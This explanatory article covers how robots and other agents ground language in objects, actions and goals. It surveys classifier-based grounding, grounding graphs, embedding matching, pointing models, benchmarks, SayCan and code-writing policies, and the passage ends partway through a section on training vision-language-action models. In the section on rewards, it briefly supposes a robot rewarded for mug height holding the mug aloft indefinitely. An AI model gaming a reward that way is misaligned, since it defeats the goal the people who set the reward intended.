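# Teaching an agent in plain language: how words are tied to objects and actions

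## What does it mean to ground an instruction?

In robotics and artificial intelligence, grounding means connecting words to what an agent perceives and can do. The agent may be a physical robot, a simulated one or a character in a video game. Its teacher is the person who instructs or corrects it, by voice or keyboard. Matuszek's 2018 overview of the field, *Grounded Language Learning*, describes the task as learning to interpret words by tying them to real-world percepts and actions.

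Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot, "Put the mug behind the kettle on the shelf." As the robot starts to move, the person adds, "No, the blue one, and lower." A human helper would probably understand both sentences, but the robot has to work out several things that neither sentence specifies.

### One request, three problems

The first sentence has two readings. "Behind the kettle" may describe the mug, in which case the mug standing behind the kettle should go on the shelf. Or "behind the kettle on the shelf" may describe the destination, in which case the kettle is on the shelf and the mug, wherever it is now, should go behind it. Grammar permits both, but the robot can usually tell which is meant by looking at the kitchen. If the only kettle is on the worktop with a mug behind it, only the first reading fits. If there is one kettle on the worktop and another on the shelf, both readings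 can fit, and the robot has to guess or ask.

Choosing a reading is part of object grounding, which means finding the thing or place in the scene that a phrase refers to, called its referent. The robot needs referents for "the mug", "the kettle" and "the shelf". It also needs one for "behind the kettle", a region with no visible edges whose position depends on whether "behind" is judged from the speaker's side or the robot's.

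Action grounding means turning a phrase into movements or commands that the agent can execute. To carry out "put", the robot has to reach, close its gripper on the mug, lift it, carry it past the kettle, set it down and let go. For a game character, the same verb might require only two key presses.

Grounding the instruction also means identifying the goal, or what counts as done. Presumably the mug should stay on the shelf after the robot lets go, upright and with the kettle undisturbed, though the person mentioned none of this. The goal is distinct from the action because many movements lead to the same end state, and a movement that works for one mug may drop another.

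The robot can get one of these problems wrong and the others right. It might put the wrong mug in the right place, find the right mug and drop it, or set the right mug on the top shelf when the person can only reach the bottom one. A correction, such as "No, the blue one, and lower", is something the teacher says to change behaviour already seen or under way. "The blue one" changes the referent, most likely of "the mug", although that would be less certain if there were also a blue kettle. "Lower" probably changes the goal from a high shelf to a low one, but if the mug is still in the air, it may be about the movement and mean that the robot should bring its hand down now. The robot could not use the correction at all without a record of the first instruction and of what it has just done.

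### Policies, rewards and pretrained models

The function that chooses an agent's next action is its policy. For an agent that takes instructions, researchers write it as

π(a | o, ℓ)

which is the probability of an action *a* given an observation *o* and an instruction *ℓ*. For the kitchen robot, *o* could be the current camera image together with the angles of the arm's joints, *ℓ* the sentence about the mug, and *a* a small displacement of the gripper. The robot acts, receives a new observation and evaluates the policy again, over and over until the task ends. In this notation, grounding is a matter of how the probabilities depend on *ℓ*. If the scene stays the same and the teacher says "kettle" where she had said "mug", movements towards the kettle should become more probable.

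One way to obtain a policy is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out actions and is trained to increase a number, called the reward, over time. In the example, a simple reward would be 1 when the mug stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. The agent learns about the goal only through the reward, so mistakes in the reward become mistakes in behaviour. If the reward were the height of the mug, the robot would get the most reward by holding the mug in the air indefinitely.

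A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on images and text and can, for instance, answer questions about a picture. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes one common way to train such a model. The model turns images and captions into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and learns to predict whether a given image and caption belong together. Matching images and captions end up close together in a shared embedding space, so a photograph of a mug lies near the words "a mug".

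A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs actions. Developers usually build one by further training a vision-language model on recordings of robots performing tasks, each paired with an instruction. Google DeepMind established this approach in July 2023 with RT-2, which produces robot movements much as a language model produces words.

### What a person needs without language

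A non-expert here is someone with no training in programming, robotics or machine learning. Without language, this person has only poor options for changing what a robot does, such as writing code. *Extensible Grounding of Speech for Robot Instruction* (Connell, 2018) presents a home robot called ELI and compares it with earlier robots, including the PR2, a $400,000 machine that could slowly fold towels, and El-E, which fetched objects for disabled people. To change what those earlier robots did, someone had to rewrite the program or set options in a graphical interface.

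Another option is a reward. To write one by hand, a person needs code that can measure where the mug is and has to anticipate how a learner might collect the reward without doing the job. A person could instead signal approval or disapproval, which needs no code. Connell objects that shouting "Bad dog!" at a robot gives it too little information. The robot could have done a huge number of things differently, so it faces a long period of trial and error. The person usually knows exactly what went wrong and could explain it in three words, "the blue one", but can't convey it through disapproval alone.

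The remaining option is demonstration, typically by steering the arm through the task repeatedly with the mug in different places. The learner then has to infer which features of the demonstrations mattered. A sentence can save many examples here too. Connell imagines a teacher who says that an insect is a moth and not a butterfly, and points to its fuzzy antennae. A learner without language would need tens of contrasting specimens and would still have to guess the relevant feature. His argument assumes that the robot already understands "fuzzy" and "antennae", so language is an efficient way to teach only once a fair amount of grounding is in place.

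Plain-language instruction also matters for oversight, because the people an agent affects can direct it only through a channel they are able to use. Someone who lives with the kitchen robot can see which mug it takes. But if the robot's choice can be changed only in code, the manufacturer or a relative who can program has to change it, and the person in the kitchen can only switch the robot off. Connell designed ELI to help older people living at home, for example by picking up a dropped phone or fetching yesterday's book. He wanted the microphone on the robot itself because he thought the seniors of the time were not comfortable with tablets, keyboards or headsets, and because any such device is one more thing to drop or misplace. He expected such help to strengthen a senior's feeling of control.

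But a person can feel in control of a robot without being so, because instructions work only if the robot grounds them correctly. If it grounds "lower" wrongly, the instruction changes nothing or changes the wrong thing.

### From hand-written meanings to learned ones

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, could already handle a sentence with the structure of the mug request. The user typed on a teletype and watched a simulated arm move toy blocks and pyramids on a television screen. One command in the sample dialogue from *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) is "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". The program first treated "the blue pyramid on the block" as the description of a single object and searched its database for one. It found none, so it took "the blue pyramid" as the object and "on the block in the box" as the destination.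 SHRDLU ran parsing, interpretation and checks on the scene concurrently, so it could use facts about the blocks to reject a guess about the grammar.

SHRDLU could ask for clarification when the scene did not show which object a phrase referred to. Told to grasp "the pyramid" with three pyramids in view, it replied that it did not understand which one the user meant. The user could also define new words. After the user defined a "steeple" as "a stack which contains two green cubes and a pyramid", the program could check whether any steeples existed and build one. It also answered a chain of "why" questions about its actions by looking up the subgoals it had recorded and tracing them back to the user's original request.

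The dialogue is a remarkable demonstration for its date, but SHRDLU did not have to recognize objects from images. Its database already recorded that a certain object was a block, was red and supported another object. Winograd had written by hand what "red", "block" and "pick up" corresponded to in the simulation. He acknowledged that he had not written the program for use with a real robot, and that its model of the world was a symbolic description with no spatial picture behind it. A kitchen robot, by contrast, starts with pixels, none of which are labeled "mug".

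Winograd also acknowledged a second limitation, which a camera would not fix. If someone says that a bottle of Coke fell on the table "and it broke", "it" probably means the bottle, but if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, "it" probably means the table. A listener chooses the right meaning by working out what the speaker wants, and Winograd judged that SHRDLU had only the most primitive version of that ability.

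*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) gave the philosophical form of the first gap its name. Harnad considered systems that manipulate symbols purely by their shape, according to explicit rules, and asked how such symbols could mean anything except to the people who read them. He compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every unknown string leads to more unknown strings. Harnad thought this would be very hard for someone who already knows another language, as it is for a codebreaker working on an ancient script, and impossible for someone who knows no language.

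He also rejected the reply that one can simply attach a camera to the symbol system, because picking out the things that symbols refer to is most of the difficulty. His proposal works from the bottom up. The system keeps analog copies of its sensory input, which are enough to tell two horses apart. From these copies it learns detectors for the features that reliably separate horses from things that resemble them, and the word "horse" becomes the name of whatever the detector picks out. Further words can then be defined using words that are already grounded this way. SHRDLU's definition of "steeple" is of this kind, and it would work on a real table only if "green", "cube" and "pyramid" had detectors.

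The problem persists beyond the programs Harnad had in mind. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies it to text in general, which is ungrounded in the same way as other symbols, and extends the remedy to verbs, since people can kick and wave before they know the words for those actions. Philosophers still disagree about what a solution would require. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and take reference to be the central one. Reference is the relation between an internal state and the thing in the world that it is about. They argue that some language models trained only on text may already have it, and that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for it.

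From here on, "grounding" means only that an agent finds the object, makes the movement and reaches the goal that the teacher's words call for. Whether the words mean anything to the machine is a separate question, and answering it would not tell us whether a robot picks up the right mug.

In practice, Harnad's detectors arrived as classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort things into those that fit a word and those that do not. In the approach that Matuszek describes, every object that a teacher has called a "lemon" becomes a positive example, and the word's meaning is the resulting classifier. A second learned component, a semantic parser, turns the sentence into a logical formula that refers to such classifiers. The system then looks for the interpretation that maximises a product of three probabilities:

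P(f | s) · P(d | v) · P(g | f, d)

Here *s* is the sentence and *v* is what the sensors pick up. The first factor scores a candidate formula *f* as a parse of the sentence, and the second scores a candidate description *d* of the scene. The third scores how well a grounding *g*, the proposed link between words and things, matches the formula to the description. In the mug example, a slightly less natural parse can still get the highest overall score if it is the only one that fits the kitchen. SHRDLU's database search did the same job, but with a yes-or-no result instead of a score.

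These systems had two weaknesses when the teacher was not an expert. In many, engineers had fixed the list of formal symbols beforehand, so a robot with no symbol for roundness could not learn "ball" as a word for a shape. Learning a concept also often took hundreds of utterances, more than Matuszek thought any ordinary user would supply for a single word.

Pretrained models have removed much of that burden. A VLM has linked "mug" to pictures of mugs before the robot enters any kitchen, and a VLA starts from those links when it learns to move. But pretraining cannot supply what is specific to one household. An image search for "lemon" will nearly always find a correct picture, as Matuszek points out, but it cannot find the mug someone means by "my mug".

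## How does an agent find the object a phrase refers to?

To find the referent of "the blue mug", an agent needs a set of candidates, such as the objects on the worktop, and a way to score how well each one fits the phrase. It then picks the candidate with the highest score. Every technique below does this in some form, but they differ in where the candidates and the word meanings come from. Engineers used to supply the meanings, whereas newer systems learn them from very large collections of captioned images. As a result, a non-expert can now use almost any word, but often can't find out why the agent picked the wrong object.

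### Testing each object with word classifiers

Matuszek, Fox and colleagues, in *Interactive Learning and its Role in Pervasive Robotics*, describe a system that learned colour and shape words for toys on a table. A depth camera records the scene, and software cuts the image into segments, one per object. A parser then turns a sentence such as "this toy is an orange cube" into a logical form:

λx. color(x, orange) ∧ shape(x, cube)

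This picks out every *x* whose colour is orange and whose shape is a cube. Each of the two symbols has its own classifier, which takes measurements of a segment's colour or shape as input and returns a probability. The phrase refers to the objects that pass both tests.

The system can also learn new words. When a sentence contains an unknown word, the system creates blank classifiers and pairs the word with each new and existing classifier, giving every pairing a very low starting weight. Training then adjusts the parser and the classifiers together. If people use "yellow" only for yellow things, one pairing comes to outweigh the others. Words such as "thing" and "toys" end up attached to no classifier.

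For training and testing, crowdworkers wrote 1,003 descriptions of objects in 142 scenes. The system had to select the objects that each new sentence described. Of the objects it selected, 81% were correct, and it found 72% of those it should have selected. When simple keyword matching replaced the parser, 92% of the selected objects were correct, but the system found only 41% of those it should have selected, so the parser helped mainly by finding objects that keywords missed.

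An engineer still had to label a starter set of sentences with their logical forms and decide what the system would measure. A teacher could therefore add "turquoise" by describing things, but could not teach "heavy" to a system that measured only colour and shape. Classifiers also need counterexamples, which people rarely offer. As Matuszek points out, someone who calls an object "a lemon" has not denied that it is yellow. She therefore compares everything people have said about each object and uses the objects with the least similar descriptions as counterexamples. This made the classifiers more accurate in all three categories of attribute she tested.

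A non-expert can check a word learned this way fairly easily, for example by having the robot point out everything on the table that passes the test for "yellow".

### Scoring the whole sentence together

A classifier for mugs cannot settle "the mug behind the kettle", because being behind the kettle is a relation between two objects. Kollar, Tellex and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized Grounding Graphs*, handle such phrases by scoring all the parts of a sentence jointly:

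score(Γ) = ∏ₘ p(φₘ = 1 | λₘ, γₘ)

Here λₘ is one phrase of the parsed command, γₘ is the object or objects proposed as its grounding, and φₘ equals 1 if they match. Γ is the full set of proposals. For the mug *m* and the kettle *k*, the product has three factors:

p(match | "the mug", m) · p(match | "the kettle", k) · p(match | "behind", m, k)

With three mugs and two kettles in view, the system has six mug-kettle pairs to compare. It can choose an odd-looking mug if that mug is the only one behind a kettle. The system builds the product anew for each sentence, based on the sentence's grammar, so it can reuse what it has learned about "behind" in a command that wasn't in its training data.

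The system represented the meaning of a spatial word as a set of weights on geometric measurements. For "on", a useful measurement is whether one object supports the other. Engineers defined these measurements by hand. The system combined them with the words in the training data to produce 147,274 yes-or-no features, then learned a weight for each. People also had to mark which object each noun phrase referred to, and the robot received a list of all nearby objects with their types and positions.

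The researchers collected 285 natural commands by showing 45 people 22 videos of a simulated forklift and asking them to type an instruction that would produce the same behaviour. On videos held back from training, the model was right 91% of the time about whether a noun phrase matched an object, and 70% of the time for phrases naming a place, such as "on the trailer".

Whole commands were harder. People who watched the forklift respond to each command accepted 47% of the responses, even though the researchers had supplied correct grammatical parses. Random actions were accepted 28% of the time. Judges accepted only 91% of the commands when shown them with the original videos, so some commands were unclear to humans too. For the 30 commands on which the model was most confident, acceptance rose to 63%, or 54% with automatic parsing, so the confidence score helped somewhat to predict when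 the forklift would be wrong.

This design helps the teacher because each phrase has its own factor, so the system can show which object it matched to "the kettle". Kollar and colleagues note that it is harder to work out which words caused a failure when a network maps a command to actions without breaking it into parts.

### Comparing words and images in a shared space

Contrastive training, which draws matching images and captions together in a shared embedding space and pushes mismatched ones apart, removes the need to teach each word separately. To ground a phrase, software divides the camera image into regions and compares each region's vector *vᵢ* with the phrase's vector *t*:

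cos(t, vᵢ) = (t · vᵢ) / (‖t‖ ‖vᵢ‖)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A softmax turns the cosines into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(cos(t, vᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(t, vⱼ) / τ)

The temperature τ is a small positive number that controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best match.

The numbers in this example are invented. Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the vector for "the blue mug" is (3, 4) and there are three mugs on the worktop.

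| Region | Invented vector | Cosine with (3, 4) | Probability at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue mug | (5, 12) | 0.969 | 51% |
| Turquoise mug | (4, 3) | 0.960 | 43% |
| White mug | (12, 5) | 0.862 | 6% |

For the blue mug, the cosine is (3·5 + 4·12) / (5·13), or 63/65, which is slightly higher than the other two. If τ were 0.01, the same three cosines would give 72%, 28% and almost 0%, so the percentages depend partly on τ and are a poor guide to how sure the agent should be.

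The probabilities also add up to 100% regardless of what is in view. If the blue mug is in the dishwasher, the turquoise mug's probability at τ = 0.05 rises from 43% to 88%, although nothing about it has changed. An engineer has to add a rule for this case, such as a minimum cosine below which the agent reports that it can't find the object.

Phrases that describe a relation, such as "the mug behind the kettle", are also difficult to match. A region cropped tightly around the mug doesn't show the kettle, so the region's vector can't encode whether the mug is behind the kettle. A larger crop may show both objects, but it no longer singles out the mug.

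A non-expert can use any phrase straight away and see which region the agent chose. But people can't interpret the individual coordinates, so the only practical response to a wrong choice is to try different words.

### Detecting objects without a fixed list

An object detector supplies the regions itself by drawing a box around each object it finds. Older detectors could find only objects from a fixed list of categories. COCO, a standard collection of labeled photographs, has 80 categories. They include "cup" but not "kettle", so a robot with a detector trained on that list cannot find the kettle by name.

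An open-vocabulary detector takes a list of objects as text, proposes boxes in the image, and scores each box against the words in the request, so the user can ask for a kettle, a ladle or a garlic press without retraining the detector. In GroundingDINO, a widely used detector of this type, the words also influence which regions become candidates.

A box around a mug usually includes some of the worktop, but a segmentation model can mark the exact pixels that belong to the object. The Segment Anything Model, for instance, takes a point or a box and returns an outline that a robot can use to separate the mug from the background.

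Researchers score each box by its overlap with the correct one, measured as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. In *GroundingPI*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) combined results over a range of overlap thresholds into a score out of 100. At finding objects by category, GroundingDINO scored 60.6 on COCO and 52.6 on LVIS, which has many rarer categories. It scored lower, at 45.2, on the RefCOCO family of tests, where a phrase describes one particular person or thing in a photo.

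The engineer's remaining jobs are to choose a detector and set a confidence threshold. A person with no training can look at the boxes drawn over the camera image and see at once whether the robot missed the kettle or labeled the toaster as a kettle.

### Answering with a point

A VLM can take the whole image and the whole sentence and reply with a location. The reply may be a box, but many recent models give a point. *PointRL* (2026) lists several uses for one: it can be a click on a screen, a target for a robot's hand or a prompt for a segmentation model. Zhou, An and colleagues (2025), in *RoboRefer*, add two reasons to prefer points in robotics. A point can land on the visible part of a half-hidden object, where a box would often include whatever is in front. And a depth camera can convert a point directly into a position in space:

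X = (x − cₓ) · d / f,  Y = (y − c_y) · d / f,  Z = d

Here (x, y) is the chosen pixel, (cₓ, c_y) is the centre of the image, *d* is the depth at that pixel and *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the focal length is 600 pixels and a mug is one metre away, an error of 20 pixels moves the target by about 3 cm, enough to miss the handle. *PointArena* (2025), a set of pointing tests that includes trials with a real arm, also reports that small errors in location can make a grasp fail.

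Most VLMs write the coordinates as text, digit by digit. Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoPoint*, argue that this forces a model to learn a complicated coordinate system for no good reason. Their model selects a piece of the image directly. It first produces a query vector *q* from its current internal state and compares it with a key vector *kᵢ* for each patch of the image:

sᵢ = kᵢ · q / √M

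*M* is the length of the vectors, 512 in this model. In training, the model applies a softmax to these scores, and at run time it picks the patch with the highest score. This patch covers 28 by 28 pixels. The model then selects one of four smaller patches inside it, and one of nine positions within that smaller patch, which narrows the location to roughly 5 pixels.

The dot product is similar to matching in a shared embedding space, but here the query comes from a model that has processed the whole sentence along with the image. The model may therefore be able to use the kettle when it selects the mug.

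Clark and colleagues also had to deal with missing objects. Once their model began to point, it had to choose a patch even if none scored well, and it sometimes produced far too many points. They added a "no more points" option, which the model chooses when that option scores higher than every patch. GroundingPI similarly outputs "None" when the requested category is absent.

Building such a model takes a great deal of labeled data, but nobody has to prepare anything for a particular kitchen. The user gives the instruction in a full sentence and sees a dot on the picture, which shows what the model chose but not why. If the dot is in the wrong place, the user could touch the right place, provided the interface allows it.

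### Remembering objects that are out of view

A robot in the kitchen cannot see the book on the bedside table, so to fetch it on request the robot needs a map that stores objects with their names and positions. A scene graph adds the relations between objects, with each object as a node and each relation, such as "on" or "next to", as a link. Zhou and colleagues built scene graphs from ordinary photographs by combining object detection, segmentation and depth estimation. They used the graphs to generate training questions, but a robot could also consult a graph of its own home, as SHRDLU consulted its database. Entries that come from cameras can, however, be wrong or out of date.

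A person can help by giving the agent a guided tour. The real forklift in *Generalized Grounding Graphs* toured its site before following any commands, and learned the names and appearance of important objects such as the truck and the tire pallet. In the same project, researchers found a way for a robot to look for things that nobody had named. They counted how often pairs of words occurred together in the tags on more than a million photos on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. A robot with these counts could work out which room was "the baby's bedroom", because only one bedroom contained a crib and a changing table.

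A map with names is probably the easiest of these representations for a non-expert to inspect and edit. Someone can see that the map lists the book as being on the bedside table, notice that this is wrong and change the entry. The engineer has to decide how long to trust each entry, since a mug is moved much more often than a wardrobe.

### How well do current models point?

Point-Bench, the fixed part of *PointArena*, contains 982 questions about images in five categories. A question might ask for the leftmost tree, all the blue cars or the handle used for pouring. Annotators marked the correct region, and a point counts as right if it falls inside. Where several objects fit, the model must also give the right number of points and cover every object. The annotators kept only questions that at most one of three models could answer, so scores from the test's release in 2025 understate how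 well models did on everyday questions at the time.

People score 89.1% on average. In March 2026, Clark and colleagues reported 70.7% for MolmoPoint-8B, the best result among the models they compared, ahead of 67.1% for Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. MolmoPoint-8B scored 85.9% on functional parts, fairly close to the human score of 92.3%. But on questions about a marked point, such as which item is closest to it, MolmoPoint-8B scored only 39.0%, compared with 86.3% for people and 67.5% for the Gemini model. That weakness matters for teaching because "no, the one next to that" is a natural correction.

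RefSpatial-Bench, from Zhou and colleagues, is closer to the mug request. It has 200 real photographs, and in each task a model must locate either an object or a free place to put something. More than 70% of the tasks take several steps of reasoning, up to five. In one example of this kind of problem, a model has to find the plate closest to the viewer, then a particular soy sauce dish, then the free space between them.

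Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. *RoboPIN* (2026) reports 21.6% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September 2026, Yu and colleagues measured 85.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their GroundingPI, a much smaller model trained specifically to locate things, scored 75.5%.

| Model | RefCOCO family (described object, box) | Dense200 (crowded scene, box) | RefSpatial (object or free place, point) | RoboSpatial context (place near an object, point) |
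|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 45.2 | 24.9 | 14.3 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75.2 | 14.0 | 49.0 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 80.2 | 31.2 | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| GroundingPI | 83.9 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.8 | 65.0 | 85.9 | 65.7 |

All the figures in the table come from Yu and colleagues, who have an interest in GroundingPI doing well. Small gaps between studies don't mean much. Yu and colleagues measured 49.0% for Qwen3-VL-4B on RefSpatial, while *RoboPIN* reports 43.0% for a Qwen3-VL model of the same size. Such differences are far too small to explain the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

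It is less clear whether reasoning in words before pointing helps a model. *PointArena* found no improvement from this in the models of early 2025. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to reason this way, rewarding it for locating the intermediate objects correctly as well as for the final point. Their model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 17.4 percentage points on RefSpatial-Bench. The two findings are compatible if reasoning helps only when each step is tied to an accurate location, but neither study tests this directly.

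An agent can also point to the right object and still move incorrectly. In *Point What You Mean* (2025), VLMs located the described targets in 60–70% of cases, while policies given the same kind of description as text succeeded in only 25%.

### What remains difficult

Identical white mugs get nearly the same score from any method that relies on appearance. The teacher has to distinguish them by position, perhaps with "the third from the left", and the robot then has to find every mug in the row before it can count. If a detector finds each mug with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it finds all of the first five only 59% of the time. *Generalized Grounding Graphs* could not interpret "the first crate" at all, because it had no way to represent a group of objects. RefSpatial's training data addresses this with scenes that contain several objects of the same type and captions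 such as "the third cup from the left". Many general models still do poorly in crowded scenes, as the Dense200 scores show.

Real robots still struggle with such descriptions. *Spa-Bench* (2026) tested five vision-language-action models on a physical arm in 2,892 trials, with tasks that included picking objects by ordinal position, relative size and count. The models could often make the required movements but did not reliably connect the spatial description to the right object or place.

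The meaning of "left" depends on a viewpoint. Suppose that the robot has a map of the table seen from above, with the kettle at *k* and a mug at *m*. If the viewer faces in the direction *f* = (f₁, f₂), the direction to the viewer's left is *l* = (−f₂, f₁), and the mug is to the left of the kettle when

(m − k) · l > 0

A person on the opposite side of the table faces in the direction −*f*. This reverses *l* and changes the sign of the result, so the robot's left is the person's right. "Behind" reverses in the same way. Some objects have their own front, so "in front of the fridge" normally means the side with the door, wherever the speaker is standing. To use that reading, a robot has to know which side is the front. Zhou and colleagues had people check the front side of the roughly 3,000 object models in their simulated scenes.

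A robot can easily work out which object is on the left or right once it knows whose viewpoint to use, but the sentence usually doesn't specify the viewpoint. Kollar and colleagues found that their model often failed on phrases such as "to the right of the furthest skid of tires" because it lacked features for the agent's position and orientation relative to the landmark. Benchmarks can avoid this problem with phrases that specify the viewpoint, such as "the leftmost tree in the image" or "the cup closest to the camera". A high score on such phrases doesn't show that a robot facing its teacher would choose the correct side.

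A phrase that relates several objects gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. "Between the kettle and the toaster" has two landmarks, and a mistake about either one moves the target. GPT-6 Astra's result on RefSpatial suggests that the best models now handle many such chains in a single image. The same may not be true of distances. The scoring rule in *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics* (2025) accepts any estimate between half and double the true distance. For "10 cm to the right of the chair", that would allow anything from 5 to 20 cm, which may be accurate enough for a footstool but not for a cup on a narrow shelf. *Point What You Mean* reports that even VLMs can't locate a spot on a bare surface from words when there is nothing nearby to mention, so the teacher has to indicate it some other way.

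Occlusion affects both which object the agent chooses and where it locates that object. When a kettle hides most of a mug, a point on the visible rim is enough to identify the mug. But if the point is a few pixels off and lands on the kettle, the depth camera returns the distance to the kettle and the hand goes there. If the mug is completely hidden, the agent can find it only from memory or by moving something.

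Parts are harder to locate than whole objects because they are small and often lack a clear edge. A robot may need to find a mug's handle to lift it and its rim to hang it up. *Pointing-VLA* (2026) reports 57.3% accuracy on a test of functional parts, compared with 40.9% for an earlier specialised model and 10.2% for GPT-4o. The gain came from predicting the whole area of the part where contact could occur. MolmoPoint-8B scores 85.9% on the functional parts in Point-Bench, but the two results are not directly comparable because the tests use different objects and questions. It is unclear which test is closer to what a robot would face in a kitchen.

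For a name that only one household uses, such as "my mug", someone could draw a box around the object in a photo, and a model could then search for matches. Yu and colleagues tested this kind of search in crowded scenes, where GroundingPI and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 92 out of 100 when their boxes only had to roughly overlap the correct ones. But the search finds everything that looks like the example, so if two people in the house own identical mugs, the robot needs other information to tell them apart, such as which hook each person uses.

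## How does an instruction become movement?

Once the robot has found the mug and the shelf, it still has to work out how to carry out the word "put". An arm accepts only numbers, such as a target position for the gripper or an angle for each joint, and the robot has to produce a long series of them from one short sentence. Developers have done this in four main ways. A language model can choose from a list of ready-made skills, or it can write a short program that controls the robot. Developers can also train a vision-language-action model to go directly from the sentence to the movement. Most recently, researchers have let a general-purpose model pick each movement target without training it for the robot. These designs differ greatly in how much opportunity the person in the kitchen has to notice a mistake before the arm moves.

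### Choosing from a library of skills

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system built around a fixed library of skills. A skill is a reusable routine, such as "pick up the sponge", with a short description and a policy that carries it out. The researchers drew up 551 skills involving 17 kitchen objects and used those that worked best.

A language model knows a lot about household tasks but not what this robot can do in this room. If someone asks it for help with a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one. SayCan therefore has the language model score each skill's description as a possible next step. A second model estimates whether the robot would succeed at that skill from where it is now. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product:

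score(k) = p(dₖ | ℓ) · p(success | s, dₖ)

Here *dₖ* is the description of skill *k*, *ℓ* is the instruction and *s* is the current state of the robot and its surroundings. Multiplying makes sense if a skill helps only when it succeeds and is the right step.

The success estimate comes from reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 if the robot completes the skill and 0 if it doesn't, so the robot's expected reward equals its probability of success. Human raters watched videos of the attempts, and an attempt counted as successful if two out of three raters agreed that it was.

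Suppose the robot is standing by the shelf, with the mug and kettle on a worktop across the room. The numbers below are invented.

| Skill | Useful as the next step | Likely to succeed now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mug | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Go to the worktop | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Place the mug on the shelf | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The robot would grab at a mug it can't reach if it used only the first column, and do whatever is easiest, regardless of the request, if it used only the second. Multiplying the two scores sends it to the worktop. SayCan then adds that step to the language model's prompt and scores every skill again. "Pick up the mug" might now get 0.70 and 0.85, which multiply to 0.595. SayCan repeats this until the language model selects "done". Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 tasks with a real robot and report that the success estimates nearly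 doubled performance compared with versions that lacked them.

A weakness of the success estimates is that they could describe a different policy from the one moving the arm. Policies that learned by imitating people succeeded more often than those that learned by trial and error, but only the trial-and-error policies came with estimates.

A non-expert can read SayCan's plan because every step is a short phrase in ordinary language. If the robot waits for approval, the person can stop it before it picks up the wrong object. Only the next step is certain, though, because the scores for later steps depend on where the robot ends up. Rewording the request changes the scores but can't add a skill. The robot can act on "the blue one, and lower" only if its library has separate skills for the blue mug and the lower shelf. Otherwise an engineer has to add them.

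### Writing a program

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) considers requests such as moving a Coke can "a bit to the right". A planner that picks from a library of skills needs a ready-made skill for this. The system in the paper instead has a language model write a short Python program that finds the can, adds a small distance to its position and places the can at the new position.

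Engineers supply functions for perception, such as one that returns the position of a named object, and functions for movement. They also write a prompt that contains a few instructions, each followed by correct code. The language model then writes code for new instructions without any further training. For the mug request, it might produce the following program, in which the function names are invented:

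```
mug = find("mug behind the kettle")
spot = find("free space on the shelf")
pick_up(mug)
put_down(mug, spot)
```

The program shows which reading of the sentence the model chose. Under the other reading, the first line would look for "mug" and the second for "free space behind the kettle on the shelf". Earlier instructions and programs can stay in the prompt, so when the person says "No, the blue one, and lower", the model can rewrite the program to look for "blue mug" and "lower shelf".

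The language model also has to turn vague words into numbers. In one prompt from Liang and colleagues, an example moved a bowl "toward the left" by 0.3 units. When asked to move a block "a bit to the right", the model chose 0.1. A program can also keep checking the scene. When the model was told to move a red block right in 5 cm steps as long as the block was to the left of a bowl, it wrote a loop that looked up both positions before each move. If a program calls a function that doesn't exist, the system has the model write it.

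Before running a program, the system rejects code that imports other software or contains certain risky commands. This protects the computer but doesn't prevent the arm from hitting the kettle. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of systems that generate code from images and text, identifies physical grounding as the main difficulty because code consists of exact symbols, while contact and calibration are uncertain. The mug can slip even if the line `pick_up(mug)` is correct. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) object that such programs leave the exact grasping points and hand positions to functions that engineers write themselves. For the mug request, most of the action grounding therefore happens inside `pick_up` and `put_down`.

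A person with no programming experience could probably follow the four lines above but would have more trouble with `get_pos('red block') + [0.1, 0]`, which is how the model expressed "a bit to the right". The coordinate that increases towards the right also depends on the robot. It is the first in the tabletop examples from Liang and colleagues, but the second in their example with a moving robot. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), another survey, describes a semi-formal programming interface called NormCode that lets people inspect a program's logic and execution record. That helps an auditor more than it helps the person in the kitchen, who in practice can change only the request.

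Code can also control movement in fine detail if the model can practise. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that moved two simulated hands over a piano keyboard, setting new joint targets every 0.05 seconds. Astra revised the program using feedback on which keys had sounded. After 33 attempts, a two-handed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" scored 0.902 on a scale where 1 means no wrong or missing notes. A Chopin excerpt reached only 0.599 after 150 attempts. The finished "Twinkle" program scored 0.903 on a C major scale it had not practised, but only 0.556 on a D major scale.

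### Training a model to go from words to movements

Developers train a VLA to reproduce the actions in its robot recordings by minimising

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ)

The sum runs over the moments *t* in the recordings. It shrinks as the model gives a higher probability to the recorded action, *aₜ*, given the camera image and the instruction.

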